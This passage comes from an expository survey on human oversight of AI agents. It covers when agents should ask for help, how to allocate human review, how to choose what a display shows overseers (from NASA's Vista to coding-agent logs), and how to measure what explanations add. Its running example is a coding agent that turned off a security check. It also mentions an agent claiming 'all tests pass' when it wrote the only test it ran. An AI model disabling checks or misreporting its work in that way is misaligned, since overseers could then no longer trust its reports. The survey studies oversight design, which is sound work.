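*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) writes the same rule as a confidence threshold. The agent should ask if its probability of being right is below 1 minus the ratio of the points lost by asking to the points lost by an error. The threshold is 98% when asking loses 1 point and 95% when it loses 2.5. The coding agent is 96% sure, so it should ask only in the first case.

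This assumes that the reviewer is always right. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studies a small model that can hand a task to a stronger one partway through an answer, and uses a formula that replaces the 1 with the helper's chance of being right. A reviewer who is right 97% of the time would lower the threshold from 98% to 95%, and the coding agent should then go ahead even if nobody else is waiting. Shaikh also points out that the agent's next step may provide evidence with little effort. If the agent can first search the code for anything that still uses the files, it may not need to ask.

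### Letting a language model estimate the gain

The agent has to estimate the 4% itself. *Value of Information: A Framework for Human-Agent Communication* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a language model does the whole calculation while it works. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. For each question it could ask, it predicts how likely each reply is and re-estimates those probabilities as if it had received that reply. The method uses these estimates to calculate the question's value of information, then subtracts a penalty for asking. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if none is above zero. To keep the list of replies short, it asks only yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions.

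The researchers tested the value-of-information method in four domains: guessing one of 100 animals, diagnosing one of 15 diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients, recommending a flight, and shopping online from a vague request. They compared it with four other approaches: never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when it was unsure, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The value-of-information method matched or beat the best of these in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the other approaches to each task and penalty for asking. It also adapted to the stakes. In one comparison, a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess, and the agent kept asking about the disease after the confidence threshold would have stopped it.

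The often-quoted gain of up to 1.36 points comes from a test with Gemini 2.5 Flash that mixed the animal and disease tasks.

| Cost of each question | Best tuned rival | Value-of-information method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

At the highest penalty for asking, the best policy was to ask nothing, which scores zero. A correct calculation would score at least zero on average, because it always includes the option of not asking. The model must therefore have overestimated the value of its questions. The researchers also chose the penalties themselves, without measuring how much of a burden a question places on a real person.

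### Several agents and one person

The harm from delay in the first example depends on who else is waiting, so an agent can't calculate it from its own task. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this problem. Each agent lacks one piece of information. In each period, the agent can either search the records for that information or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send a question to a person whom all the agents share. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. An agent can keep searching after it asks, and withdraws the question if it finds the answer. In the model, the person's answers and the information found by searching are always correct.

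In one example, the person is always available and three tasks are stuck. Task A loses 4 points for every period it waits, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer by searching. Task B loses 1 point per period, and its agent has a 10% chance. Task C loses half a point per period, and its agent has no chance. The table shows the expected total points lost, including small deductions for searching and asking.

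| First question answered | Only A and B waiting | A, B and C waiting |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.10 | 7.65 |
| B | 6.14 | 7.36 |
| C | – | 7.86 |

With two tasks, A and B, the person should answer A first because it is urgent. Adding a third task, C, reverses the order of A and B, although neither has changed. If the person answers B first, A's agent will probably find its own answer, and the person can go straight to C. Wang and his co-authors conclude that no priority score calculated from each task alone can always pick the right question.

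Their remedy is to compute the exact best plan for each task alone and for each pair of tasks, which shows how many more points are lost when two tasks share a person. If two stuck tasks can only get answers from someone who is available half the time, the second waits two extra periods on average. If it loses 0.75 points per period, it loses 1.5 points from the wait, the same delay loss as in the first example. The policy adds these pairwise losses and picks the plan for the next period with the smallest total loss.

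On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, this method came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average. It cost 18% less than always asking about the most urgent task, and 29% less than searching once and then asking. Most of that advantage came from weighing searches against questions sensibly, since a policy that did this for each task separately cost only about 1% more. Considering the tasks together matters more in bigger groups. In a separate set of simulations, it saved 2.3% over that policy with four tasks and 12.1% with 48. When language-model agents carried out four purchasing tasks with a scripted human and searching was expensive, the saving averaged 11.2% if the human was rarely available, though that figure is very uncertain because it comes from only ten sets of tasks. There was no saving if the human was always available.

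An agent with other work to do should often ask sooner, because it can work while it waits. In one case, adding one unit of work increased from 50% to 75% the chance that the person had to answer, and this was still the best plan. A manager who judges agents by how rarely they ask would penalise the right behaviour.

### Capping the number of questions

Companies may find it easier to set an interruption budget, a limit on how many questions an agent can ask per task. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested limits of one to three with eight models in four areas of customer service. Each agent had its own simulated user, another language model that revealed preferences only when asked. The researchers counted each question as one unit of attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking, as judged by a language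 model.

| Questions allowed | Attention saved | Task reward kept | Gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The last column is a fairer measure of the loss from a limit than the third column, where the loss looks very small because the agents could earn much of the reward without asking anything. Whether a limit is worthwhile depends on the value of the user's time. Without a limit, questions after the third question earned about 1.8 reward points (out of 100) per unit of attention, so the limit is better for a user who would give up more than that to save a unit of attention.

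Under a budget, asking one question can rule out a later one, even when each agent has its own user. An agent with one question left makes a mistake by asking one worth 3 points if it will probably need to ask one worth 5 later. Zhang and colleagues tested a review step that checked each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers. It cut demands on the user's attention by another 13% with little loss of reward. Without the record, the review made the choice of questions worse.

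They also tried an adapted version of Dong and colleagues' method under the same limits, with three models. For the same amount of attention, its reward was 4.6 points lower than with a plain limit. This is weak evidence against the original method, because the adapted version scored a question by how much it would raise the probability of the most likely interpretation. That score measures certainty but not payoffs, which is also the problem with information gain in the release example.

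The study also gives some evidence about what makes interruptions tiring. Two annotators compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. Excluding ties, they judged the conversation with the less worthwhile questions to be more tiring about 74% of the time. The number of words in the questions predicted their judgements little better than chance. However, the annotators were reading transcripts and were not being interrupted themselves.

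### Sending people to part of a case

Sometimes a company has already decided how much human review it can afford, and has to decide where to use it. One option is to have an AI assess every aspect of a case and send people to only a few. It is tempting to choose the aspects on which the AI is least reliable, but Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, show that this is not quite right. Under a linear model, the value of a human judgement on aspect *j* is

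$$\beta_j^2 \times \mathrm{Var}(H_j^{\perp})$$

*H_j*<sup>⊥</sup> is the part of the human judgement that the AI's scores can't predict, and *β_j* is how strongly that part predicts the final outcome. Suppose an AI marks every paper's clarity 20 points too high. Subtracting 20 corrects this bias, so a human opinion on clarity would add nothing. A human opinion on originality is valuable if the AI gives every paper about the same mark for it, while people's marks vary widely and affect the decision.

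Tan and colleagues tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They divided peer review into ten aspects and tried to predict each paper's average reviewer score, on a scale of 1 to 10. Predictions from GPT-5-mini's assessments alone had an average error of about 0.70. The error was 0.481 with human judgements on all ten aspects, and 0.475 with the AI's assessments plus human judgements on the three best aspects. When humans judged only two aspects, choosing those on which the AI would probably disagree most with people gave errors 0.08 to 0.14 higher than choosing them by the rule.

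The rule picked the same three aspects for every paper: the evidence for the claims, originality and significance. A fixed list would have worked as well, so the method's contribution was to find that list. The rule never picked ethics, because fewer than 4% of reviews discussed it, which left almost no variation to predict. The researchers recommend that whoever runs the process reserve such aspects for human reviewers in advance. An overseer of the coding agent would have to do the same for rare and serious problems, such as disabled security checks.

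These results are probably optimistic, because a language model extracted the human judgements from old reviews, and the same reviews supplied the scores to predict. No reviewer answered questions about selected aspects. When the judgements came from one reviewer and the scores from the others, judgements on two aspects still closed 86% to 94% of the gap between using the AI alone and using everything. The study doesn't show that anybody would save time, since a reviewer must read the paper either way.

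### Learning which tasks need people

The other option is to spread reviews across many kinds of task and learn along the way where they are most useful. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) proposes an algorithm for this, TRD-UCB. For the coding agent, each kind of task might be a type of code change, and the aim would be to estimate each type's average quality. An AI rates every change and people rate a few. The estimate is the average human rating, corrected for any difference between the AI's ratings of those few changes and its ratings of all of them.

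The precision of the estimate for task *q* depends on *A_q*, the variance left in the human ratings after the best use of the AI's. If the overseer knew this variance, the best number of human labels would be

$$n_q \propto \sqrt{\frac{w_q A_q}{c_q}}$$

where *w_q* is the task's importance and *c_q* the cost of a label. This is Neyman allocation from the last section, with importance and cost added. A task with four times the leftover variance gets twice the labels.

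The overseer doesn't know each task's variance at the start, so TRD-UCB estimates it from a few labels. The algorithm then assigns the next label to the task with the highest *w_qA_q/(c_qn_q²)*, which is roughly how much one more label would reduce the error per unit of cost. With ten labels each, a task with a variance of 4 scores 0.04 and one with a variance of 1 scores 0.01. The algorithm uses an optimistic upper bound in place of each estimated variance, so that it returns to tasks that looked easy only because their first few labels happened to agree.

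In simulations with 100 tasks, TRD-UCB needed up to 22.7% fewer labels than an equal split to reach the same accuracy. On a real survey of 68 questions, where GPT-4.1-mini predicted each person's answers, it needed at most 4.5% fewer. Below about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question, an equal split was more accurate, mainly because of the yes-or-no questions. If early answers to one of these were nearly all "yes", the estimated variance fell and the algorithm switched to other questions while its estimate was still poor. An overseer who can get only a dozen reviews of each type of change should probably divide them equally among the types.

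### When the AI is wrong about itself

Suppose the coding agent puts the chance that the deletion is unwanted at 1% when it is really 4%. It values an answer at 0.5 points, so it doesn't ask and misses a net gain of 1 point. An error of three percentage points can cause this mistake, and many models make much larger errors. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on predicting hotel cancellations, loan approvals, toxic comments and film preferences. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. One small model, Qwen3.5-9B, was off by as much as 41 percentage points.

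The models also switched from asking to acting at different thresholds. When told how accurate a prediction was likely to be, GPT-5-mini switched at an accuracy of about 53% and GPT-5-nano at about 91%. Training can fix this part of the problem. After DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked cost calculations, it used the accuracy figure in the prompt to make the right choice almost every time, even on a type of task it had not trained on. Without that figure, it made up its own and was right only about 84% of the time. Shaikh likewise proves a bound on a hand-over policy's extra cost in terms of how badly calibrated the model is, and concludes that better calibration matters more than a cleverer rule.

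An agent may also fail to notice that there is anything to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withholds information that agents need. The agents passed 75% to 89% of tasks when they had complete information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to decide whether to ask for it. Dong and colleagues' method can fail in the same way, because if the model never generates the user's actual intent as a possibility, the method assigns no value to a question that would reveal it.

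Overconfidence causes a different problem when several agents share one reviewer. An agent that mistakes an outdated record for the answer will withdraw its question, and the reviewer will never see it. Wang and colleagues assume this doesn't happen. The agents in their purchasing study rejected all 276 misleading sets of documents, but the researchers caution that this reflects how they designed the documents. A budget limits how many questions an agent can ask, but it can't make an overconfident agent ask them.

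The peer-review rule can work even if the AI is always too generous, as GPT-5-mini was when it recommended accepting 2,166 of 2,246 rejected papers. The rule fails if the AI's errors change after the rule is fitted, for example because authors learn to write papers that the AI rates highly. TRD-UCB is the least exposed to such changes because it compares the AI's answers with people's and doesn't use the AI's stated confidence, but Ye and colleagues have not tested what happens if the model or the population changes.

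If the AI's confidence determines which cases go to people, as in one fact-checking experiment discussed later, overseers therefore need a check that doesn't depend on that confidence. An overseer can review a random sample of, say, 200 steps that the agent took without asking. If the agent put the chance of an unwanted step at 1%, about 2 of them should be unwanted. If the true chance is 4%, about 8 will be. At 1 point per review, the sample uses 200 points. Correcting the agent's estimate would gain 1 point on each later step of this kind, so the audit would recover those points after 200 such steps.

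## Choosing what to display about a single case

When an agent stops to ask about a step, someone has to choose what to show the reviewer, because the record of one coding task can run to thousands of lines. An overseer chooses a check before knowing its result, but a program that chooses what to display already has the whole record. It only has to work out which parts are worth the reviewer's time.

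### Watching the Space Shuttle's engines

NASA faced this problem in the early 1990s, when flight controllers in Houston watched the Space Shuttle's engines through a stream of sensor readings. In *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, Horvitz and Barry (1995) explain that if something went wrong while an engine was firing, a controller had to let it burn, stop it, or redirect fuel to other engines. Letting a faulty engine burn could destroy the Shuttle, and stopping the engine too early could force the Shuttle to ditch in the ocean.

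The main screen was crowded, and trends appeared on further screens, which *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to the Display of Information for Time-Critical Decisions* (Horvitz, Ruokangas and colleagues, 1992) describes as large tables of numbers. In 1991, NASA and the aerospace company Rockwell began the Vista project to make these displays more manageable. The team built a model that linked each possible fault, including sensor faults, to the readings it would produce. The model could calculate the probability of every fault from the latest readings.

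### What one more item is worth

To decide which readings to show, Horvitz and Barry defined the expected value of revealed information (EVRI). The program first finds the action that would look best to someone who had seen only the displayed evidence, *D*. It scores that action using probabilities based on all the evidence. Then it adds the extra item, *e*, to the display, finds the best action again, and scores that in the same way. The value of the item is the difference between the two scores:

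$$a(D) = \arg\max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}\big(u(a,s)\mid D\big)$$

$$\text{EVRI}(e) = \mathbb{E}\big(u(a(D+e),s)\mid \text{all}\big) - \mathbb{E}\big(u(a(D),s)\mid \text{all}\big)$$

Suppose the display for the coding agent shows only that it passed the test suite. Given that result alone, the chance of a flaw is 1.4%, so the overseer would release the agent. The full record also contains a log entry from another task, in which the agent turned off a security check and later turned it back on. Given this entry as well, the chance of a flaw is 34%, and releasing the agent has an expected score of 10 − 34, or −24 points. Seeing the entry would lead the overseer to hold the agent instead, which scores 0, so displaying the entry is worth 24 points.

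Now suppose the record contains another entry that raises the chance from 34% to 60%. An overseer who has seen the entry about the security check would already hold the agent, so showing the new entry as well is worth nothing. The new entry still makes the security entry more valuable, because the program scores actions using all the evidence. Releasing the agent would now lose 50 points, so showing the security entry is worth 50.

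An item's value can also be negative. Suppose the other entry shows instead that a tester had told the agent to turn off the security check, which brings the chance of a flaw back to 1.4%. Showing only the alarming entry would make the overseer hold back an agent whose release is worth 8.6 points, so that entry's value is −8.6. Free information never hurts an ideal decision-maker on average, but a single known item can still mislead.

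A program could in theory compare every combination of items, but there are so many that Horvitz and Barry suggest valuing items singly or in related groups. They also suggest searching for the smallest set of evidence that leads to the same action as the full record. In the last example, that set is just the clear result from the suite.

### Reading time and real readers

On the Shuttle, outcomes got worse with delay, so in the net expected value of revealed information each payoff depends on the action, the fault, and the time taken to read the display. An item that points to the right action can still do harm if the engine fails while the controller is reading it.

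In the coding agent example, suppose each minute of reading subtracts 0.1 points from the value of the information. Reading the full log takes an hour, and reading an extract with the entry about the security check takes a minute. Either would change the overseer's decision from release to hold, but the log has a net value of 18 points and the extract 23.9.

So far the calculation assumes that the reader always draws the right conclusion. The expected value of displayed information (EVDI) replaces the best action with a probability for each action that the actual operator might take. Leaving out reading time, the formula is

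$$\text{EVDI}(e) = \sum_{a}\big(P(a\mid D+e) - P(a\mid D)\big)\,\mathbb{E}\big(u(a,s)\mid \text{all}\big)$$

Suppose 5% of overseers would hold the agent after seeing only the clear result, and 60% would hold it after also seeing the security entry. If the full evidence puts the chance of a flaw at 34%, showing the entry is worth 55% of 24 points, or 13.2. An ideal reader wouldn't need the further entry that raises the chance to 60%, but if it persuades enough hesitant overseers to increase the share who hold the agent from 60% to 90%, it is worth 30% of 50 points, or 15.

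Calculating EVDI requires predicting what operators will do. To model what trainees would believe, Horvitz and Barry asked people who trained flight controllers to start from the full model of the engines, remove the distinctions and links that a trainee wouldn't know about, and estimate the probabilities again. They still had to guess how trainees would act on those beliefs. They tried assuming that trainees always choose the option that looks best to them, and also that trainees are only more likely to choose it. Because EVDI takes so much work, and because only experts made decisions during flights, Horvitz and Barry thought EVRI was better for live monitoring and EVDI more promising for training.

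### What NASA put into service

The Vista-II system, which went into service at Mission Control in 1993, ranked possible faults by probability and possible actions by expected utility. It used a probability threshold, rather than any of the three measures, to decide how much detail to show. In *Vista Goes Online*, Barry, Horvitz and colleagues explain that the full list of faults replaced a short summary when the probability of any fault passed the threshold, which the controller could set with a slider.

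Displaying whatever exceeds a probability threshold is simpler than using EVRI, but it may show details of a likely fault that couldn't change the controller's action and omit an unlikely fault that requires stopping the engine at once.

The team used EVRI only in a prototype of the next system, Vista-III, which highlighted critical readings in colour. They also built models of trainees for EVDI, but Horvitz and Barry don't describe any deployed display that used these models. They report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic about Vista, but they report no controlled measurement of whether it improved decisions.

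### Readers who allow for the selection

Showing evidence may be useful even when a system recommends actions, as Vista-II did. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, argue for showing a few facts about each case because the reader may have information that the algorithm lacks and can combine it with those facts. A reader can also check a fact against the file, whereas a summary written by a language model may contain mistakes.

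In their model, an algorithm sees every feature of a case and highlights at most a fixed number of them. The reader knows how features usually go together, fills in the missing ones as well as possible, and makes a decision. The algorithm and the reader want the same outcome. Guo and Spiess compare two kinds of reader:

- A *sophisticated* reader allows for why the algorithm chose those features.
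- A *naive* reader uses the highlighted values but draws no conclusion from the choice.

For example, suppose a program displays failing tests whenever there are any. If it displays nothing about tests for a particular code change, a sophisticated reader infers that the tests passed. A naive reader assumes this change is as likely as any other to have failed its tests.

Suppose there are many independent warning signs, each present in 20% of cases, and the display has room for a tenth of them. If it always shows the same signs, the average squared error in the reader's beliefs about the case is 0.144 per sign. If it shows signs that are present in this case, Guo and Spiess's formulas give an error of 0.096 for naive readers and 0.080 for sophisticated ones. Sophisticated readers do better because they can infer that some of the signs not shown are absent.

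A display designed for sophisticated readers can, however, become a kind of code. Guo and Spiess give an example with two numbers. One is 0 or 1 and the other is, say, 0 or 9, with all four combinations equally likely. The display can show only one number, so it shows the small one if the total is odd and the large one if the total is even. A sophisticated reader who sees that the small number is 1 knows the total is odd, so the large number must be 0. This reader always gets both numbers right. A naive reader guesses 4.5 for a missing large number and has an average squared error of 10.25. Always showing the large number would reduce that error to 0.25.

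Guo and Spiess also prove that finding the best display rule for sophisticated readers is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every such problem efficiently. It remains NP-hard even when every feature is a yes or no and the display can show only one. The problem is hard because what a sophisticated reader infers from a highlighted feature depends on every other case in which the algorithm would have highlighted it, so the designer can't decide what to show in one case without considering all the others.

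For a naive reader, the algorithm can treat each case separately. It tries each small set of features, works out what the reader would do after seeing them, and keeps the set with the lowest loss. If it can show up to three of 43 features, there are 13,288 sets to try, including the empty set. If it can show up to ten, there are about 1.9 billion sets of exactly ten alone, so in practice the algorithm uses greedy selection.

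Designing for naive readers also seems safer. With the same display, a sophisticated reader whose beliefs are accurate does at least as well as a naive one, although a different display might have suited the sophisticated reader much better. Many people do read naively. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) reports an experiment in which a substantial fraction of participants considered only the information in front of them. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports that many people were not sceptical enough about information that others had withheld, unless they got repeated feedback.

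### A trial with house prices

Guo and Spiess tested the method on survey data from 1,521 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul, with 44 characteristics for each home, including its owner-reported value. A simulated naive reader saw a few characteristics of each home and estimated the rest. The display could never show the home's value. Half of the loss came from errors in estimating that value and half from errors in the other characteristics, weighted by importance. The loss was scaled so that a reader who sees nothing has a loss of 1.

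| Features shown | Best fixed list tested | Most unusual features of each home | Chosen for each home, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.929 | 0.392 |
| 3 | 0.575 | 0.632 | 0.249 |
| 10 | 0.385 | 0.460 | 0.160 |
| All 43 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.236 |

With ten features, choosing them separately for each home cut the loss by 58% compared with the fixed list and by about a third compared with showing everything. When the program could stop as soon as no further feature helped, it typically stopped at 25 features and had a loss of 0.132. Showing each home's most unusual features did worse than the fixed list, which is further evidence that surprise is a poor guide to what people need to see.

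These results probably overstate the benefit. The program chose which features of a home to show by finding the ones that brought the reader's estimates closest to the truth, including the true price. In real use, the price would be unknown, just as it would be unknown whether the coding agent is flawed. Access to the true price lets the program show the features that make an expensive home look expensive and leave out those that suggest otherwise.

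That may be the main reason ten features beat all 43. Guo and Spiess say weakly related features add noise to the reader's estimate of the price. But a reader with accurate beliefs who sees every feature makes the best estimate those features allow, so a program that knew only the features could not improve on that estimate on average. The advantage over a fixed list is probably smaller than 58%, but it is easier to believe because a real program would know each home's other characteristics.

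All the readers were simulated. The sophisticated ones, which draw conclusions from what a display leaves out, did slightly worse than the naive ones on the real homes (a loss of 0.264 compared with 0.249 for three features). They did better on artificial homes that matched their assumptions (0.229 compared with 0.271). Such conclusions can backfire if the reader has the wrong idea of what cases are usually like.

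### When showing less helps

One sounder reason for withholding detail is that people misjudge how much an item matters. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a doctor who predicts a patient's risk from up to three tests. The tests' true weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor weights them at 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15.

| Tests the doctor sees | Average squared error |
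|---|---|
| None | 0.14 |
| The two with weights of 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.0925 |
| All three | 0.2525 |

Hiding a test adds the square of its true weight to the error, and showing it adds the square of the doctor's mistake about the weight. The most informative test adds 0.09 if hidden and 0.25 if shown, so this doctor does better without it. In general, a display should include a test if the doctor's mistake about its weight is smaller than the weight.

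But a doctor who never sees the most informative test never learns to use it. Suppose the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once. Showing all three tests gives an error of 0.2525 for the first patient and none after that. Showing only the best pair gives 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each one after, so its total error is larger by the third patient. Hiding the test is sensible for a single urgent case but a mistake for a doctor who will see hundreds of patients. A display that also showed how much weight to give the test might avoid both problems.

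Showing only some of the facts can also mislead a reader who has no mistaken beliefs. In another of Guo and Spiess's examples, there are two alarms, and it is equally likely that neither, only the first or only the second has gone off. Suppose neither has. A reader who sees nothing gives each alarm a one-third chance of having gone off, for a total squared error of 0.22. If the display shows only that the first alarm is silent, a naive reader gives the second a one-half chance, and the error rises to 0.25. Showing both would reduce the error to zero. For this case, the display should show both alarms or neither.

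*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence about the records of coding agents. AI reviewers looked for problems in 339 pieces of code written by coding agents, and the study measured how many of 882 listed problems they found. A language model had made the list by comparing each piece of code with a reference solution.

| What the reviewer had, besides the code | Problems found |
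|---|---|
| Nothing more | 23.0% |
| The coding agent's full log | 25.9% |
| Only the messages from the log | 29.0% |
| A list of questions to investigate, each linked to events in the log | 30.4% |

Reviewers with the full log retrieved only about 10% of its text, and in two of the six combinations of coding model and review tool they found fewer problems than reviewers without it. Reviewers with either of the shorter views did better on average. The list of questions helped most with problems that had made the code fail its tests. The share of these that reviewers found rose from 22.9% to 40.4%, though there were only 51 of them.

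Some of the gain over the code alone may come from knowing the user's request, which only the reviewers with material from the log saw. This doesn't affect the comparison between the full log and the shorter views. Inspecting the code before consulting the full log also helped, and reviewers who did this found 27.1% of the problems. Luo and colleagues didn't count false alarms, and people may not respond to logs as AI reviewers do.

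### What to leave available on request

In every combination, reviewers with only the code found between 13 and 29 problems that reviewers with the list of questions missed. A selected view can draw attention away from faults that nobody thought to ask about. As with choosing tests, EVRI doesn't count the benefit of showing evidence of a fault that the program's model doesn't include.

A display should therefore make the full record easy to open. The first Vista prototype let controllers open any data from a small menu, and Vista-II let them override the program's choice of screens. A controller may also know something that makes a hidden reading important. The next section discusses how to measure what a reader already knows.

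*Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes linking each item in a summary of a coding agent's work to the step in the log it came from. A program would confirm that the step exists and contains the quoted text. The summary would also separate what the agent claims from what its tools recorded, and show whether each test belonged to the project or was a script the agent wrote. For example, a reviewer who reads "all tests pass" could see at once that the agent wrote the only test it ran. Estes and colleagues have not yet tried these summaries with reviewers.

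Since naive readers don't draw conclusions from what is missing, the display should also include a line about what it leaves out, such as "38 other readings, all normal". This takes a second to read and spares the reader from guessing. If the program has hidden an item because readers tend to misjudge it, the line should include that fact too.

Highlighting is more cautious than hiding because everything stays on the screen, but the choice of what to highlight still matters. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) cites a study in which highlighting the parts of AI-written code most likely to need editing led to faster and more targeted edits. Highlighting based on the probability the model assigned to each part when generating it did not have that benefit.

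All these methods assume that the display's designer wants the overseer to decide well, which may not be true, as a later section discusses. Even if the designer does, a link to the full record offers little protection if nobody opens it. An overseer can test a display by reading the full record for a random sample of cases and counting how often the hidden part would have changed the decision.

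## Measuring what an explanation adds to what the overseer already knows

A display can present the right facts clearly and still be useless if the reader has already worked them out. To find out whether an explanation is worth reading, an overseer has to compare the decisions people make with it to those they would have made without it.

### Why an ideal decision-maker gains nothing

Programs compute most explanations from a model's inputs and its prediction. Common examples are scores for how much each input mattered, highlighted words and similar past cases. Guo, Ustun and Hullman give a short proof that such an explanation adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has the inputs and the prediction. It can therefore help only people who leave some of that information unused.

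Let *x* be the inputs, *ŷ* the prediction and *z* the explanation. Since *z* depends only on *x* and *ŷ*, the probability of seeing all three in state *s* is

$$p(x, \hat{y}, z \mid s) = p(z \mid x, \hat{y})\; p(x, \hat{y} \mid s)$$

The first factor on the right is the same in every state, so it cancels in Bayes' rule and the ideal decision-maker's beliefs do not change. By the same argument, the prediction itself adds no information for someone who has all the model's inputs.

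This applies even to an explanation that gives the probability that the prediction is right. An ideal decision-maker could calculate that probability unaided from knowing how inputs, predictions and outcomes are related, which real people don't know. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that even a rational person who is uncertain about the quality of an AI's predictions will struggle to find a rule that makes real use of the AI and still guarantees a better result than ignoring it.

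Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe three kinds of people whom an explanation can still help. The first reads the inputs imperfectly, and the explanation may make the same information easier to take in. The second has accurate beliefs but chooses erratically, and may do better by using the explanation to judge when to follow the prediction. The third does not know how the inputs or the predictions relate to the outcome, and could use a probability that the prediction is right but not highlighted words.

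### Three measures of an explanation's value

Write *R*( ) for the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees only what is in the brackets, with ∅ for nothing. Let *X* be the inputs and *A* the decisions people make without the explanation. Guo, Ustun and Hullman define

$$\text{Theoretical value} = R(X) - R(\varnothing)$$

$$\text{Human-complementary value} = R(X) - R(A)$$

$$\text{Behavioural value} = B_{\text{with}} - B_{\text{without}}$$

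where *B* is the average payoff that real people achieve with or without the explanation.

Suppose reviewers judge whether code changes are faulty, and half of the changes are. An ideal decision-maker would be right 90% of the time with the whole record and 50% with no information, so the theoretical value is 40 percentage points. The reviewers are right 70% of the time, and an ideal decision-maker who saw only their verdicts could do no better than follow them, so the human-complementary value is 20 points. If a trial shows that an explanation raises the reviewers' accuracy to 75%, its behavioural value is 5 points, a quarter of those 20.

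The theoretical value depends on the task and is the same for every explanation. One can compare explanations by how much an ideal decision-maker would gain from each on its own. Suppose an ideal decision-maker who saw only a set of highlighted warnings would be right 65% of the time, 15 points better than guessing. If the warnings mark only faults that the reviewers already catch, adding them to the reviewers' verdicts leaves accuracy at 70%, so the warnings contain no complementary information.

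The second measure, human-complementary value, is based on what an ideal decision-maker could do with people's decisions, which may be better than what the people did. Verdicts from a reviewer who is always wrong are as informative as verdicts from one who is always right, since anyone who noticed could reverse them. Human-complementary value therefore measures the information missing from people's decisions, but not the losses from using information badly. An explanation that corrects such mistakes can have a behavioural value higher than its human-complementary value.

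### Recording decisions first

Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, recommends taking the measures in order. The developer first checks that the task has a high theoretical value. If the best fixed action does nearly as well as a decision based on the details of each case, no explanation of those details can help much. Next, the developer records people's decisions without explanations and calculates how much information they are missing. A trial that assigns explanations at random is worth running only if both values are high. The developer can then compare the gain with the two earlier figures.

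Random assignment matters because reviewers who choose to read explanations may be more careful anyway. The groups with and without explanations should see the same inputs and prediction, or the trial will also measure the effect of differences in those.

A trial alone would show whether the explanation worked, but a disappointing result would be hard to interpret without knowing how much the reviewers could have improved. A gain of 1 point is most of the possible improvement if they could have gained 1.5 points, but only a small part of it if they could have gained 20.

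### Two earlier experiments

Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied the measures to two published experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. In the other, they judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. The comparison group saw the AI's prediction without an explanation.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
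| Deceptive reviews | Highlighted words that mattered to the model | +10 | 7 to 13 |
| Deceptive reviews | Two similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| Deceptive reviews | Words highlighted at random | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| Book reviews | Four kinds | 0 to +1 | all include or touch 0 |
| Beer reviews | Four kinds | −2 to 0 | one entirely below 0 |

The measures account for much of the difference between the tasks. People are poor at spotting deception, and in that task their unaided decisions contained only about a fifth of the available information. The real highlights and the similar reviews each contained between a quarter and two fifths of what people were missing. In the sentiment task, nearly all the explanations contained almost no complementary information. Guo, Ustun and Hullman say the calculation would have predicted this failure before the study began, though they did the calculation afterwards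 and on only two experiments.

The measures are less useful for explaining *why* people got better at spotting deception. Highlighting random words reveals nothing about what the model found important, yet it produced 7 of the 10 points of improvement, and the intervals overlap. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more closely. It may also have made them follow the prediction more often, which would raise accuracy because the AI in this experiment was much better at the task than the people, as Fok and Weld point out in a survey discussed below. With a worse AI, that gain would disappear or become a loss. An overseer who tests an explanation should therefore include a group that sees a meaningless version of it.

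### Valuing a signal given the person's own decisions

The same approach can value any signal, including the AI's prediction. Guo, Wu and colleagues define the complementary value of a signal *V*, given a person's decisions *D*, as

$$R(D, V) - R(D)$$

The value a signal adds to an overseer's decisions is how much an ideal decision-maker who already had those decisions would gain from also seeing the signal. A low value means either that the signal is irrelevant to the decision or that the overseer has already used the information in it.

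In the release example, the test suite was worth 3.38 points to an overseer who knew only that 6% of agents are flawed. The suite's complementary value depends on what the overseer's judgement already reflects.

| Basis of the overseer's own judgement | Complementary value of the suite (points) |
|---|---|
| A quick log review | 3.38 |
| Study that is as accurate as the suite but makes independent mistakes | 0.02 |
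| The suite's result, which the overseer already follows | 0 |

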